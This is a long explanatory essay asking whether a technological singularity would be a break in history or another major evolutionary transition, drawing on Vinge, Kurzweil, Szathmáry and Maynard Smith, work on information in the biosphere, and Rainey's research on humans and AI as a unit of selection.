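# Is the technological singularity a break in history or another major evolutionary transition?

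## What a technological singularity and a major evolutionary transition are

The technological singularity is a supposed future point at which machines surpass human cognition and change becomes too fast or too strange for past experience to be a guide. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea in the second half of the twentieth century, and it is now a standard term in debates about artificial intelligence (AI). Biologists use the term "major evolutionary transition" for a handful of events in the history of life that changed how living things pass on information or that created a new kind of individual. Examples include the origins of complex cells and of many-celled bodies, and the best-known list ends with human language.

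Some writers expect the arrival of superhuman machines to be a break unlike anything before it, while others add it to biologists' series of major evolutionary transitions. Whether these views conflict depends on how the terms are defined. Writers use "break" in several senses, and biologists disagree about what qualifies an event as a major transition.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops following its ordinary rules, for instance by growing without limit. Applying the term to human history goes back to John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician and computer pioneer. In *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about accelerating technology and the changes it brought to human life. These changes seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race",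 after which human life as people knew it could not continue.

The obituary gives the conversation one sentence, in Ulam's paraphrase, and Ulam (1957) told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in a letter that he had written the first draft in haste, so the exact wording is limited evidence of what von Neumann meant. The surrounding text offers some help. Just before the sentence, Ulam quoted von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose their curiosity about science and turn to entirely different things. On the next page, he described von Neumann's political forecasts, which drew on an enormous knowledge of history, as a sort of "analytic continuation", a mathematical method for extending a function beyond the region where its values are already known. That method fails at an essential singularity. Ulam may not have intended the connection, but it suggests reading the singularity as a point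 in history that extrapolation from the past does not reach. (Von Neumann's own extrapolations worked well up to 1945, but he then wrongly expected another calamity almost at once.) Ulam's sentence about the conversation does not mention a superhuman machine or any other specific cause.

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good described a possible cause of the singularity, in a passage that Vinge (1993) quoted in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he expected an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design better machines and machine intelligence grows rapidly. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good thought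 it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, linked the word "singularity" to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. In a 1983 essay for the magazine *Omni*, excerpted in *What is the Singularity?*, a chapter on the futurist website Transpolitica, he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. History would then reach a point that nobody could see past, which he compared to "the knotted space-time" inside a black hole. His better-known 1993 essay described four routes to that point: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. The first three depend largely on hardware, which had improved steadily for decades,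 so Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge expected a runaway because he compared machine intelligence with evolution. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to test each solution in the world. Humans can test solutions in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought machines that ran such tests at much higher speeds would open a regime as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. He compared the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth. The evolutionary comparison was therefore part of the text that made the singularity famous, not a correction brought in by biologists, and Vinge used it to support the claim of a radical break.

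Vinge also noted that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity, and without it he foresaw only a glut of technical riches. He also described how his forecast could fail. If people could not automate the design work needed to improve hardware, performance would level off, and the result would look like a golden age but also be an end of progress.

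The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to its widest audience in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In a passage that Transpolitica reproduces, he describes the singularity as a period when technological change will be so rapid and so deep that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". He predicted it for 2045, based on what he took to be an exponential rise in the power of technology, which he traced back through a chart of milestones to the beginnings of life. Vinge's singularity leaves humans behind, but in Kurzweil's they merge with their technology and advance with it, as the subtitle *When Humans Transcend Biology* indicates.

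### Four senses of discontinuity

Later definitions tend to combine these claims. Transpolitica's has four parts: an unprecedented discontinuity in human history, set off by machines more intelligent than humans, complete within a decade at most, with outcomes that are practically impossible to foresee. A reader could accept that such machines will set off a change lasting no more than a decade and still reject the other two parts. It helps to split "discontinuity" into four senses, because the singularity could be a discontinuity in some of them and not in others.

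The literal sense of "singularity" is *divergence*, in which a quantity in a model goes to infinity at a finite date. For example, a coin spinning on a table rattles faster as it settles. In an idealised model of the motion, the rattle's frequency rises without limit at a definite moment, although a real coin stops.

A short equation shows how divergence arises. Let x stand for whatever is growing, say technological capability, let t be time in years, and let a be a constant. Under ordinary exponential growth, dx/dt = ax, the growth rate stays at a for ever. Now suppose instead that

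dx/dt = ax²

Dividing both sides by x gives a growth rate of ax, which rises with x. If x starts at x₀, the solution is x = x₀ / (1 − ax₀t), and the denominator reaches zero when t = 1/(ax₀). With x₀ = 1 and a = 0.01 per year, that happens in year 100.

| Year | x when dx/dt = ax² | Growth rate at that moment | x with steady growth of 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% a year | 1 |
| 50 | 2 | 2% a year | 1.6 |
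| 90 | 10 | 10% a year | 2.5 |
| 99 | 100 | 100% a year | 2.7 |
| 100 | infinite | infinite | 2.7 |

This happens because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Going from 1 to 2 takes 50 years, from 2 to 4 takes 25, and from 4 to 8 takes 12.5, and the endless series of intervals adds up to exactly 100 years. For the first half of the century, an observer with imperfect data would struggle to tell the two curves apart.

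No physical quantity becomes infinite, so the equation in such a model must stop describing the world by the date it gives, and it can't be used to predict what happens instead. Exponential growth never diverges and has no special date, since any stretch of the curve looks like any other once the axes are rescaled. Kurzweil's exponential therefore gives no singularity in this sense. He chose 2045 as the year in which he expected machine intelligence to exceed the sum of human brainpower by a wide margin. Vinge wrote of "an exponential runaway", but his argument has machines creating still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale". If the intervals shrink by a constant factor, growth follows the same pattern as when each doubling takes half as long as the last, and it diverges, at least on paper.

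A *break in pace* is a weaker condition. Growth jumps to a rate outside the earlier trend and may then continue steadily at the new rate, without ever becoming infinite. For example, a village might add two or three houses a year for a century, then two hundred in the year after a railway station opens. The jump has no precedent in the village's own records, but it has several in the records of the county, where other villages got their stations earlier. Whether a change counts as a break in pace depends on how much of the past one takes as the trend, and much of the disagreement over the singularity is about that choice.

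In a *change of mechanism*, a new process becomes the main source of change. Replacing a wood stove with a gas boiler changes the mechanism that heats a house, although the rooms may stay at the same temperature. Similarly, a new mechanism of change may leave the pace of change the same. Vinge claims that the mechanism changes at each step from natural selection to human thought to machine thought, and he derives the change of pace from the change of mechanism.

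The last sense is a *limit of prediction*: those living before the event cannot foresee what follows it. Expectant parents, for example, know roughly when their child will be born but have very little idea what sort of person the child will be in twenty years. Vinge held that the limit arises because lesser minds cannot anticipate greater ones. But an outcome can also be unpredictable without unusual speed, novelty or a superior mind. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell wrote in 1873 of "singular points", and among the examples that Transpolitica quotes is a rock, loosened by frost, that balances on a mountainside. A push too small to measure decides which valley it rolls into.

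### The eight transitions of 1995

In *The major evolutionary transitions* (1995), the biologists Eörs Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith suggested that some lineages became more complex through a limited number of particular events, which changed the way living things store and transmit information. Eukaryotic cells, the large cells with a nucleus that make up animals, plants and fungi, are more complex than prokaryotic ones such as bacteria, and animals and plants are more complex than single-celled eukaryotes. Szathmáry and Maynard Smith also wrote that there is no theoretical reason to expect lineages in general to become more complex with time, and no empirical evidence that they do. On this account, the transitions happened in certain lineages, and no law requires another to follow.

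Their book of the same year, *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, listed eight transitions. The table follows the summary in *The evolution of information in the major transitions* (Jablonka and Lamb, 2006), which also sorted the eight by whether separate units joined into a larger one. The last column shows what happened to each in the revised list in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0* (Szathmáry, 2015).

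| | Before | After | Do separate units form a larger one? | In the list of 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Replicating molecules | Molecules in compartments (protocells) | Yes | Kept |
| 2 | Independent genes | Chromosomes | Yes | Now part of the origin of protocells |
| 3 | RNA as both gene and enzyme | DNA as gene, proteins as enzymes | No | Kept, as the origin of the genetic code and the prokaryotic cell |
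| 4 | Prokaryotes | Eukaryotes | Yes | Kept |
| 5 | Asexual clones | Sexual populations | Special case | Now part of the origin of eukaryotes |
| 6 | Single-celled eukaryotes | Organisms with many specialised cells | Yes | Kept |
| 7 | Solitary individuals | Colonies with non-reproductive castes | Yes | Kept |
| 8 | Primate societies | Human societies with language | No | Kept |

In major evolutionary transitions, units that once replicated independently often join and can then replicate only as part of the whole. This happened to genes in protocells, prokaryotes in the eukaryotic cell, and cells in multicellular bodies. The parts also often divide the labour between them. Early in the history of life, RNA molecules probably both carried hereditary information and sped up chemical reactions, two jobs that interfere with each other. Once DNA carried the information and proteins sped up the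 reactions, proteins did not have to serve as templates for their own copying, so they could take on a far wider range of functions.

The remaining feature is a new system of inheritance. Such systems tend to start out "limited", able to pass on only a few types, and the important ones become "unlimited", with vastly more possible messages than individuals that will ever live. DNA and language are both unlimited. In many-celled organisms a further system, epigenetic inheritance, works on top of DNA. Liver cells and skin cells carry the same genes, but chemical marks and other cell structures preserve the difference between them when they divide. Szathmáry insists that nobody ever claimed all three features for every transition. Maynard Smith similarly agreed, in an interview for Web of Stories, that nearly all the transitions apart from language join lower units into a higher one.

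The list's loose criteria leave room for additions. Jablonka and Lamb objected that the 1995 list was based on an almost entirely genetic view of information, and they proposed the nervous system as a further major transition. The nervous system changed how cells signal to one another and what kind of individual an animal is. It also made a new kind of heredity possible, since animals with brains can learn behaviour from each other and pass it on. Szathmáry has not adopted the proposal, but he counts the nervous system among the field's unsolved problems as a "filial transition", in which a new system capable of evolution arises inside an existing organism.

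Szathmáry's 2015 revision also removed the separate entry for sex, because mating pairs do not become parts of a larger unit or give birth to mating pairs, and because sex seems to have arisen along with the eukaryotic cell. It added an entry for plastids, the bodies inside plant cells that carry out photosynthesis, bringing the new total to seven. Plastids descend from bacteria that a eukaryotic cell engulfed long after eukaryotes had established themselves, and several eukaryotic lineages seem never to have had them. Szathmáry also divided each transition into three phases (the larger unit forms, it persists, and it evolves further) and added a category of "limited transitions", which show the usual features but never led to a great branching of new forms. He adds that a given case can be judged limited or major only over time on the scale of the tree of life.

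*Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* points out that simpler and more complex levels coexist after a transition. The word "transition" can wrongly suggest that the new form replaces the old, but bacteria remain abundant some two billion years after the first eukaryotes.

### The broad definition and the narrow one

Whether machines can be added to this series depends on how a major transition is defined. The broad definition, from 1995, includes any event that changed how heritable information is stored and passed on. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015) uses a narrower definition, limited to transitions in which units that once reproduced separately come to reproduce as one. It sets two conditions. The parts must depend on each other so completely that they can replicate only within the larger unit, and conflict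 among them must be slight enough for biologists to treat the whole as a single organism with a single interest in reproduction.

These requirements are strict. Some slime moulds meet neither requirement; they live as single cells for many generations and gather into a many-celled fruiting body only in harsh conditions. Social aphids have little internal conflict, but their queens can still breed without the soldiers. Melipona bees are fully dependent on one another but have too much conflict. Leaf-cutter ants and honeybees meet both requirements. West and colleagues judge that humans meet neither. The genetic code, sex and language all fall outside the definition.

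The philosopher Samir Okasha also prefers the narrow definition. In *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, a paper that shares its title with the 1995 book, he finds the phrase about how organisms transmit information too unclear to define anything. He argues that the events covered by the narrow definition really resemble one another, as a general theory of transitions requires. Szathmáry defends the broad definition by arguing that the two strands belong together in practice. Many-celled bodies could not have developed specialised organs without epigenetic inheritance, and insect colonies could not work as units without signalling and social learning. On the whole, the field has moved towards Okasha's view. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, a 2025 paper, describes a shift of attention since 1995 towards the nesting of individuals within larger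 individuals.

Biologists follow David Queller in dividing transitions in individuality into fraternal and egalitarian ones. A fraternal transition joins related units. The cells of an animal's body descend from a single fertilised egg, so a skin cell that leaves no offspring still helps copies of its genes reach the next generation through the egg or sperm. Such groups benefit first from their size, and specialisation comes later. An egalitarian transition joins unrelated units. The standard example is the eukaryotic cell, which arose when one microbe took up another whose descendants became mitochondria, the structures that supply the cell with energy. The partners differ from the start, and each contributes something the other lacks. Neither can reproduce on the other's behalf, so both must keep reproducing, and the union lasts only if neither does so at the other's expense.

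The definitions conflict over the eighth transition. Szathmáry concedes that human groups are too short-lived to count as individuals in the way a body or a beehive does. He keeps them on the list because language gave humans an unlimited system of inheritance and let unrelated people negotiate a division of labour, so that culture is now "where the main action is going on". Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023), in *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, still treat it as an open question whether human society is, or may become, a new level of individual. This dispute complicates the comparison with machines, because the precedent Vinge chose, the rise of humankind, is the transition whose place in the series biologists most often contest.

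Neither definition mentions speed, so an event can qualify whether it took a thousand years or a hundred million. It can also qualify whether or not an observer could have predicted it. A major transition can still be a sharp break. Szathmáry calls the divide between prokaryotes and eukaryotes "the biggest known evolutionary discontinuity", and it has been on the list from the beginning. Of the four senses of discontinuity, the broad definition comes close to requiring one, a change of mechanism. According to *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, the point of the original theory is that a change in the basis of inheritance alters how evolution works and what can evolve afterwards, which is very nearly a change of mechanism. A discontinuity in divergence, pace or prediction would need separate evidence. In which of these senses, if any, would the arrival of superhuman machines be a discontinuity,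 and would counting it as a major transition rule any of them out?

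## Whether AI is a new way of storing and passing on information

Under the broad definition, AI belongs among the major transitions if it changes how heritable information survives and spreads, so the relevant kind of discontinuity is a change of mechanism. AI might give information a new route from one generation to the next, or it might become the main source of new information. Evidence of a new route is not evidence of a new source, because a technology can pass on information without creating any, as the photocopier does.

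### The case for counting AI

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Google's chief technology officer for technology and society, argues that AI is a major transition in *Evolutionary Transition*, the tenth chapter of his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025). In his view, AI became general when developers moved from models for single tasks, such as reading handwriting, to large language models, which learn to predict text and can then attempt any task a user can describe. He compares that step to the arrival of ENIAC, the general-purpose computer of 1945. He considers the changes since the move to large language models dramatic but "of degree, not of kind", so he sees no further threshold ahead and rejects the usual timeline, in which narrow AI gives way to human-level AI and soon afterwards to superintelligence and the singularity. He then uses the history of life, and the three features biologists associate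 with major transitions, to work out what sort of break AI is.

One feature of major evolutionary transitions is that units which once replicated independently come to replicate only as parts of a larger whole. Agüera y Arcas sees a parallel in new symbiotic partnerships between people and machines, and he cites their mutual dependence as evidence. According to an account he quotes, the Pirahã, an Amazonian people, can walk into the jungle without tools and return three days later with baskets of food. City dwellers have lost such skills and, like a cell outside the body, could not survive alone. He also imagines a nuclear explosion in space above the United States that destroys most of the country's electronics. The country would have coped in 1924, when half of its households had no electricity, but he would expect mass death today. AI systems in turn depend on people and on the farms that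 feed those people.

This dependence is real, but it is not the loss of independent reproduction described on the list. The ancestors of mitochondria reproduced on their own before they joined another cell, but computers never did, so they have no such independence to lose. People can still have children without computers. Whether people and computers could ever reproduce as a single unit is a question for the narrow definition.

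Another feature is a division of labour. Agüera y Arcas argues that before the 2020s, computers stored information and ran fixed programs, while human brains did all the more complex modelling of the world. Machines now share that work, and he expects artificial predictors soon to outnumber people. But he also expects AI to become capable of any kind of information work, and later of a great deal of physical work. In a division of labour, each partner leaves some work to the other, and it is not obvious what such machines would leave to people. He retells a thought experiment by the futurist Martin Ford in which tireless aliens who work for nothing put most of humanity out of a job.

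The remaining feature is a new form of information storage and transmission. Agüera y Arcas describes trained models as "compressed distillations" of humanity's collective intelligence. Individuals know surprisingly little. In a study he cites, most people could not correctly draw the frame, pedals and chain of a bicycle, even if they owned one. The knowledge a civilisation needs is spread across millions of people and documents, and a model trained on those documents combines much of it in a single object that anyone can question. This is the strongest of his three matches, and the broad definition depends on it.

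He writes at one point that AI "may represent yet a further major transition", but elsewhere he treats the matter as settled. Either way, he places AI in a series of transitions that goes back to the first cells, so it can be a change of mechanism without being the first such change.

### From genes to trained models

Whether trained models are a new carrier of information depends on how they differ from earlier carriers. *Information in the Biosphere* (Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp, 2016) compares RNA, DNA, human culture and digital code as things that replicate. *Major Evolutionary Transitions and the Roles of Facilitation and Information* (Robin, Denton and colleagues, 2021) sorts information into five levels, from genes to the output of computers. The table draws on both papers and adds a row for trained models.

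| Carrier | What passes on | How faithfully | Who or what does the copying | How selection works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genes | Sequences of DNA, and of RNA before it | One error in 10⁸ to 10¹⁰ for DNA, one in 10⁴ to 10⁶ for RNA | The machinery of the cell | Some variants leave more offspring than others |
| Nervous systems | Learned behaviour | Loosely, since the learner rebuilds what it observes | The animal that learns | Animals keep habits that work, and others imitate them |
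| Spoken language | Words and what they convey | Low; words and sounds drift | Speakers and listeners | People repeat what they find useful or memorable |
| Writing | Texts | Medium with scribes, high with printing | Scribes, later printing presses | Readers and publishers decide what to keep and reprint |
| Digital storage | Strings of bits | One error in 10⁶ to 10¹⁷, depending on the system | Computers, mostly on people's instructions | People download, share and edit some files and ignore others |
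| Trained models | The numerical settings of a network, and through them patterns in its training data | The settings almost perfectly, the data only in summary | Computers, under developers' direction | Developers and users choose which models to keep |

Copying fidelity limits how much information a carrier can hold. RNA copies with so many errors that a long RNA genome would soon fill with harmful mutations. Gillings and colleagues put the genomes of RNA viruses at no more than about 30,000 letters, while the DNA of cells runs from a million letters to a hundred billion. Writing made a similar difference to culture, since repeated retelling would introduce too many errors to preserve something as long as an encyclopaedia. Digital copying can be more accurate still, because a theorem of information theory shows that engineers can make the error rate as small as they like, provided they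 stay within the channel's capacity.

Systems of inheritance differ in range as well as fidelity. In *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution*, the computer scientist Peter Turney (2018) points out that young chimpanzees learn to fish for ants with sticks by copying adults, but that such imitation is a limited system of inheritance. Language is unlimited, like DNA, because both combine a small set of units into sequences of any length. Writing, digital storage and trained models can hold more information and copy it better, but they cannot repeat the step from limited to unlimited inheritance, because that already happened with language.

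The best reason to consider trained models a new kind of information carrier is that their learned skills can be copied exactly. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2025) observes that culture always passes between minds through some outward form, such as speech, a diagram or a demonstration, from which the learner has to rebuild the skill. A French teacher's students have to learn the language for themselves, but when an engineer copies the settings of a model that has learned to translate French, the copy immediately translates as well as the original. Ordinary software can also be copied exactly, but somebody first has to understand the procedure and write it down. Training produces abilities that no programmer wrote down and that people often cannot explain. Robin and colleagues call the output of such systems "dark information" because nobody can reproduce it without the machine. Their example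 is face recognition, where the only way to test the program is to check whether its answers are right.

Training is a second kind of copying, from the data into the network, and it is far from exact. The network keeps statistical patterns and loses most of the detail. Copying a model is therefore an excellent way to pass on what it has learned, but a poor way to preserve the data it learned from.

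Selection has changed less. Gillings and colleagues describe selection among digital files as closer to Lamarck than to Darwin. Jean-Baptiste Lamarck held that organisms pass on characteristics they acquire during life. Similarly, most of the 750 million edits that Wikipedia had received by 2016 were deliberate improvements, whereas genetic mutations are random. But deliberate change was already typical of culture. Robin and colleagues note that human innovations can arise intentionally, through trial and error or by combining existing practices, without a lucky mutation. Competition that runs mostly without people is more clearly new. Gillings and colleagues give the example of computer viruses and antivirus programs, which compete for billions of machines.

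### Measuring the digital world against the living one

Gillings and colleagues also estimated that the world stored about 5 × 10²¹ bytes of digital information in 2014, some 500 times what it would take to record the genome of every living person. The amount had doubled roughly every two and a half years for three decades. They put the DNA in all the cells on Earth at about 1.3 × 10³⁷ bytes and projected that digital storage would match it in about 110 years if it kept growing at 30 to 38% a year.

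These figures are now out of date, and they don't fully support the paper's claims. The projection of 110 years requires growth at the top of the range. At 30% a year, the same calculation gives about 135 years. According to the abstract, digital information had reached "a similar magnitude" to information in the biosphere, but by the paper's own estimates, the biosphere's DNA held more than two quadrillion times as much.

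*Planetary Scale Information Transmission in the Biosphere and Technosphere* (2023) later used a rough model to compare how much information living things and technology transmit each second, rather than how much they store. It estimated about 10²⁴ bits a second for the biosphere, roughly a billion times the figure for technology. Turney cites a finding that telecommunications capacity per person grew by 28% a year between 1986 and 2007, and at that rate technology would catch up in a little over eighty years. But steady exponential growth eventually overtakes any fixed quantity, so these dates mainly restate the assumption that growth will continue.

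The amount of information is a poor guide to how it is stored and passed on. The cells of a human body mostly carry the same genome, and a popular video may sit on thousands of servers, so the totals for both DNA and digital storage count the same message many times. Gillings and colleagues' figures on the switch to digital storage are more relevant. Digital storage almost entirely replaced earlier media in about thirty years, growing from less than 1% of the information that people stored by technical means in the mid-1980s to more than 99% by 2016.

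Gillings and colleagues conclude that a major transition merging biology, technology and society is already under way. Robin and colleagues are more cautious and divide the history differently. They put electronic files on the same level as written texts, since both store human symbols outside the body, and reserve a new level for information that computers create. They treat even this new level as a possible "facilitating" event, necessary for a later transition but not sufficient to cause it. Their example is the complex cell, which existed for perhaps a billion years before large plants and animals transformed the Earth. On their account, the new mechanism may already exist without yet being the main source of change.

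### Levels of control, and a singularity in the past

The idea of a series of evolutionary leaps that continues into human society is older than the biologists' list. Valentin Turchin, a Soviet-American researcher in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, described such a series in *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977). In a passage reproduced on the website organism.earth, he described a "metasystem transition" as the integration of several systems "so that a new level of control emerges". He called it the quantum of evolution, and his examples included many-celled organisms and human society, both of which Szathmáry and Maynard Smith listed eighteen years later.

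Turchin and Joslyn (1993) arranged such transitions as a ladder. Control of position is movement, and control of movement is a simple reflex. Further up, control of reflexes makes it possible to learn associations, control of associations is human thinking, and control of thinking is culture. In *Human thinking*, Turchin explains the step from learning associations to controlling them. An animal comes to associate two things only if it meets them together, usually many times, and it cannot choose its associations. A person can deliberately connect things that have never occurred together, and Turchin holds that thinking consists of this freedom.

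Agüera y Arcas credits Turchin as a forerunner and emphasises that each new level predicts the world better. Turchin, however, defines a new level by control, which is a more demanding test for AI. AI would have to control culture as culture controls thinking. An archive that held all of culture but controlled none of it would not be a new level, whatever its size. In 2016, Gillings and colleagues pointed to algorithms that already chose what people saw online, set prices and assigned work to employees. These were the beginnings of such control, but people still decided what the algorithms were for.

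The writer Max Bennett goes further back. Agüera y Arcas reports his argument that "the singularity already happened", when language and later writing let people accumulate knowledge and technology began to ratchet upwards over the past several thousand years. Agüera y Arcas finds this defensible but points out that people had language long before this acceleration, so language alone cannot explain it. He attributes it to cities and the division of labour within them. *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial*, in the Harvard Gazette, describes a talk in which he also traced a "human intelligence explosion" to the formation of societies. *AI as social technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, instead dates the start of the singularity to the Industrial Revolution, two centuries ago.

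These proposals differ by thousands of years because each treats a different change as the decisive one. They also stretch the word "singularity". Vinge used it for a runaway process, and Transpolitica's definition allows a decade at most, whereas a cultural ratchet operating over several millennia is neither sudden nor beyond the understanding of those who live through it. The proposals still offer a claim about mechanism, that at some point culture overtook genetic change as the main source of change in human life. If so, AI could be the next break of that kind, but not the first.

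### Whether the list still excludes anything

Agüera y Arcas also counts farming, cities and industry as major transitions. Farming made people, crops and animals newly dependent on one another. Cities added specialised trades, along with written records, schools and banks, which he compares to DNA because they carry the instructions for running an urban society. The Industrial Revolution joined people to heat engines, and he likens the energy this released to the energy mitochondria supply to complex cells.

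Each of these qualifies for a different reason. There is a fair case for including cities under the broad definition, because they depend on new ways of keeping records. A steam engine neither stores nor passes on information, and supplying energy is not one of the three features. The list has no obvious end if a single feature, or even a good analogy, is enough, but requiring all three features makes it very short and excludes language.

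Turney's work shows how easily the list of transitions grows. He asked what lets evolution keep producing novelty, and proposed five conditions. Things must reproduce, vary in ways that can be inherited, and differ in how many offspring they leave. They must also be able to split apart and fuse into larger wholes, and their parts must cooperate. He then applied these conditions to seven biological transitions, to language, and to seven cultural transitions taken from the sociologists Patrick Nolan and Gerhard Lenski: the domestication of plants, the domestication of animals, copper and bronze, the plough, iron, fossil fuels, and information technology.

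All fifteen transitions meet Turney's proposed conditions. The plough qualifies because farmers with oxen could work more land, and the resulting surplus supported larger and more complex societies. Turney counts the larger society as a fusion and growing specialisation as cooperation, since specialists have to rely on one another. He kept sex on his biological list although Szathmáry had removed it, reasoning that "the more transitions our proposed conditions can handle, the better".

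That is a reasonable aim for someone who wants to build simulations that keep inventing, but it doesn't help us decide whether AI belongs on the list. Turney tested his conditions only on changes that other scholars had already judged to be major, so his test can't show that the conditions exclude lesser ones. Almost any large change in how people work produces bigger organisations and more specialists, and the railway and the joint-stock company would presumably meet the conditions too. His account also doesn't support the claim that the mechanism has changed, because the same five conditions cover the first chromosomes and his latest case, information technology.

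Enormous consequences, which Agüera y Arcas could claim for all his additions, are not enough to make a change a major transition. Photosynthesis altered the whole planet, but it neither created a new kind of individual nor gave life a new way to pass on information. Robin and colleagues introduced a separate term for changes that transform ecosystems to avoid confusing them with major transitions.

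Robin and colleagues also show that the information criterion can exclude candidates when biologists apply it strictly. They remove insect colonies from the list, contrary to most current opinion, partly because colonies do nothing new with information. Insects laid scent trails before they lived in colonies, and young queens that leave to found new colonies take none of the old colony's trails with them. Robin and colleagues suspect that a bird teaches its chicks more than any ant colony passes on to its successors.

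The same standard would remove most of the human additions to the list. Farming, ploughs, iron and steam engines may have spread by word of mouth, writing and print, but none of them was a new way to store or pass on information. Writing would stay, but digital storage is doubtful because it holds the same kinds of symbols in a better medium. Trained models have a stronger claim because they let a learned skill be passed on without anyone having to learn it again. The objection that the list grows too easily is therefore strong against including farming and industry, but much weaker against including AI.

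### Models as libraries and markets

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) accept that AI changes how information spreads, but argue that it is a mistake to see large models as intelligent agents in the making. They compare the models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. A market price condenses many facts about production into one number, which buyers can act on without knowing those facts. A large model similarly condenses a vast body of text, and can also rearrange it on request. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

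Farrell and colleagues note that advances in printing helped bring about the Enlightenment and the French Revolution, so the comparison is not meant to make AI seem unimportant. They do mean it to change what people expect of AI. In a newsletter quoted in the blog post *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025), the political scientist Henry Farrell wrote that the view "pushes Singularity thinking to one side".

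It is a much weaker objection to the idea of a major transition. Shalizi, one of the paper's four authors, defines a cultural technology as one that modifies the process by which culture passes from mind to mind, which is very close to the broad definition. If large models are a cultural technology in this sense, they belong in the same family as writing. Whether writing counts as its own transition or as part of language depends on how finely the series is divided. Agüera y Arcas and his critics can agree that AI is a new way of passing on information.

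The two accounts disagree about where new information comes from. Farrell and colleagues argue that people and other animals can explore a changing world, revise their beliefs about it and form new goals. Cultural technologies spread the results, but would have nothing to spread without those abilities. Large models tend to be most accurate on what is common in their training data and least accurate on what is rare or entirely new. Robin and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of machine learning. They define their fifth level by computers' ability to create new information without the direct involvement of any living thing, and they cite programs that devise problem-solving methods with no added human input.

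The dispute is partly over what counts as new. Farrell and colleagues themselves expect that large models may reveal patterns in human knowledge that no individual has seen, and a scientist who found such a pattern would be credited with a discovery. The dispute is also about the state of the technology. In March 2025 they wrote that artificial systems were "at the moment" very far from matching the human ability to find things out, and they allowed that this could change. If systems improve, that judgement could stop being true even if their account of transmission remains correct.

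Farrell and Shalizi restated the position in 2026, calling AI another stage in a "Long Industrial Revolution". They add that the largest language models are so expensive to train that developers update them only at long intervals. What a model discovers between updates is learned by its successors only if developers include it in a later round of training.

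## Whether humans and AI could become one unit of selection

Under the narrow definition, humans and AI would have to form a single unit of selection to count as a major transition, not just pass on information in a new way. A unit of selection varies, reproduces and resembles its parents, so natural selection can act on it as a whole. This would be a discontinuity in the sense of a change of mechanism, because selection would act on a new kind of thing. Paul Rainey, an evolutionary biologist at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology in Germany, has argued since 2023 that humans and AI could form such a unit, perhaps without anyone intending it.

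### How a group becomes a unit of selection

A honeybee colony meets all three requirements. Colonies differ from one another, they produce daughter colonies, and the daughters resemble their parents because each colony descends from a single queen. The crowd at a bus stop meets only the first requirement, because crowds differ from one another but one crowd does not produce the next.

It is hard to explain how any group acquired these properties, because selection among groups can't begin until groups reproduce, so it can't be what first made them reproduce. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, suggests that the environment supplies the missing properties first. Biologists call this ecological scaffolding, and he illustrates it with a pond.

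The cells in the pond need oxygen and have used up most of what the water holds. There is plenty at the surface, but cells can grow there only if they have something to cling to, such as a reed. One cell settles on each reed and multiplies into a mat. The reeds stand too far apart for the mats to merge, so the mats can differ. In time a mat grows too heavy and collapses, leaving a bare reed. A cell from a surviving mat drifts over and founds a new mat, which resembles the parent mat because it grew from one of that mat's cells. The spacing of the reeds and the deaths of the mats are therefore enough to make the mats vary, reproduce and inherit traits, even though the cells have evolved no ability to live in groups.

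Selection now acts on two timescales, the time it takes a cell to divide and the time it takes a mat to found another. Cells that divide quickly do well within their own mat, but if they make it collapse early, it has less time to send cells to other reeds. Cells that grow more slowly and produce more of the glue that holds the mat together can do better in the long run. Rainey expects that the mats will eventually evolve features that the pond first imposed on them, such as a life cycle that alternates between cells that build the mat and cells that leave it. Bacteria have evolved such life cycles in laboratory experiments. Mats with this kind of life cycle would remain units of selection even without the reeds.

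### The red and green experiment

The cells in a mat are relatives, so the pond models a fraternal transition. Humans and AI would need an egalitarian one, in which the main difficulty is heredity. Each partner can multiply at its own rate, so a successful combination may not produce offspring that share it.

Rainey reports an experiment on this problem by Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell, who used two strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. The strains differed only in a fluorescent protein that made one red and the other green, so an even mix looked yellow. The experimenters started 60 communities with equal numbers of each strain. Every 48 hours they chose 30 communities and discarded the rest. They then took two samples of about 100 cells from each chosen community and used each sample to start a new one. In one version they chose the communities closest to an even mix, and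 in the other they chose at random.

After 35 cycles of choosing communities at random, green cells had taken over every community because they grew faster than red ones. When the experimenters instead selected for an even mix of green and red, selection among communities overcame selection among cells, and the communities were still yellow after 35 cycles.

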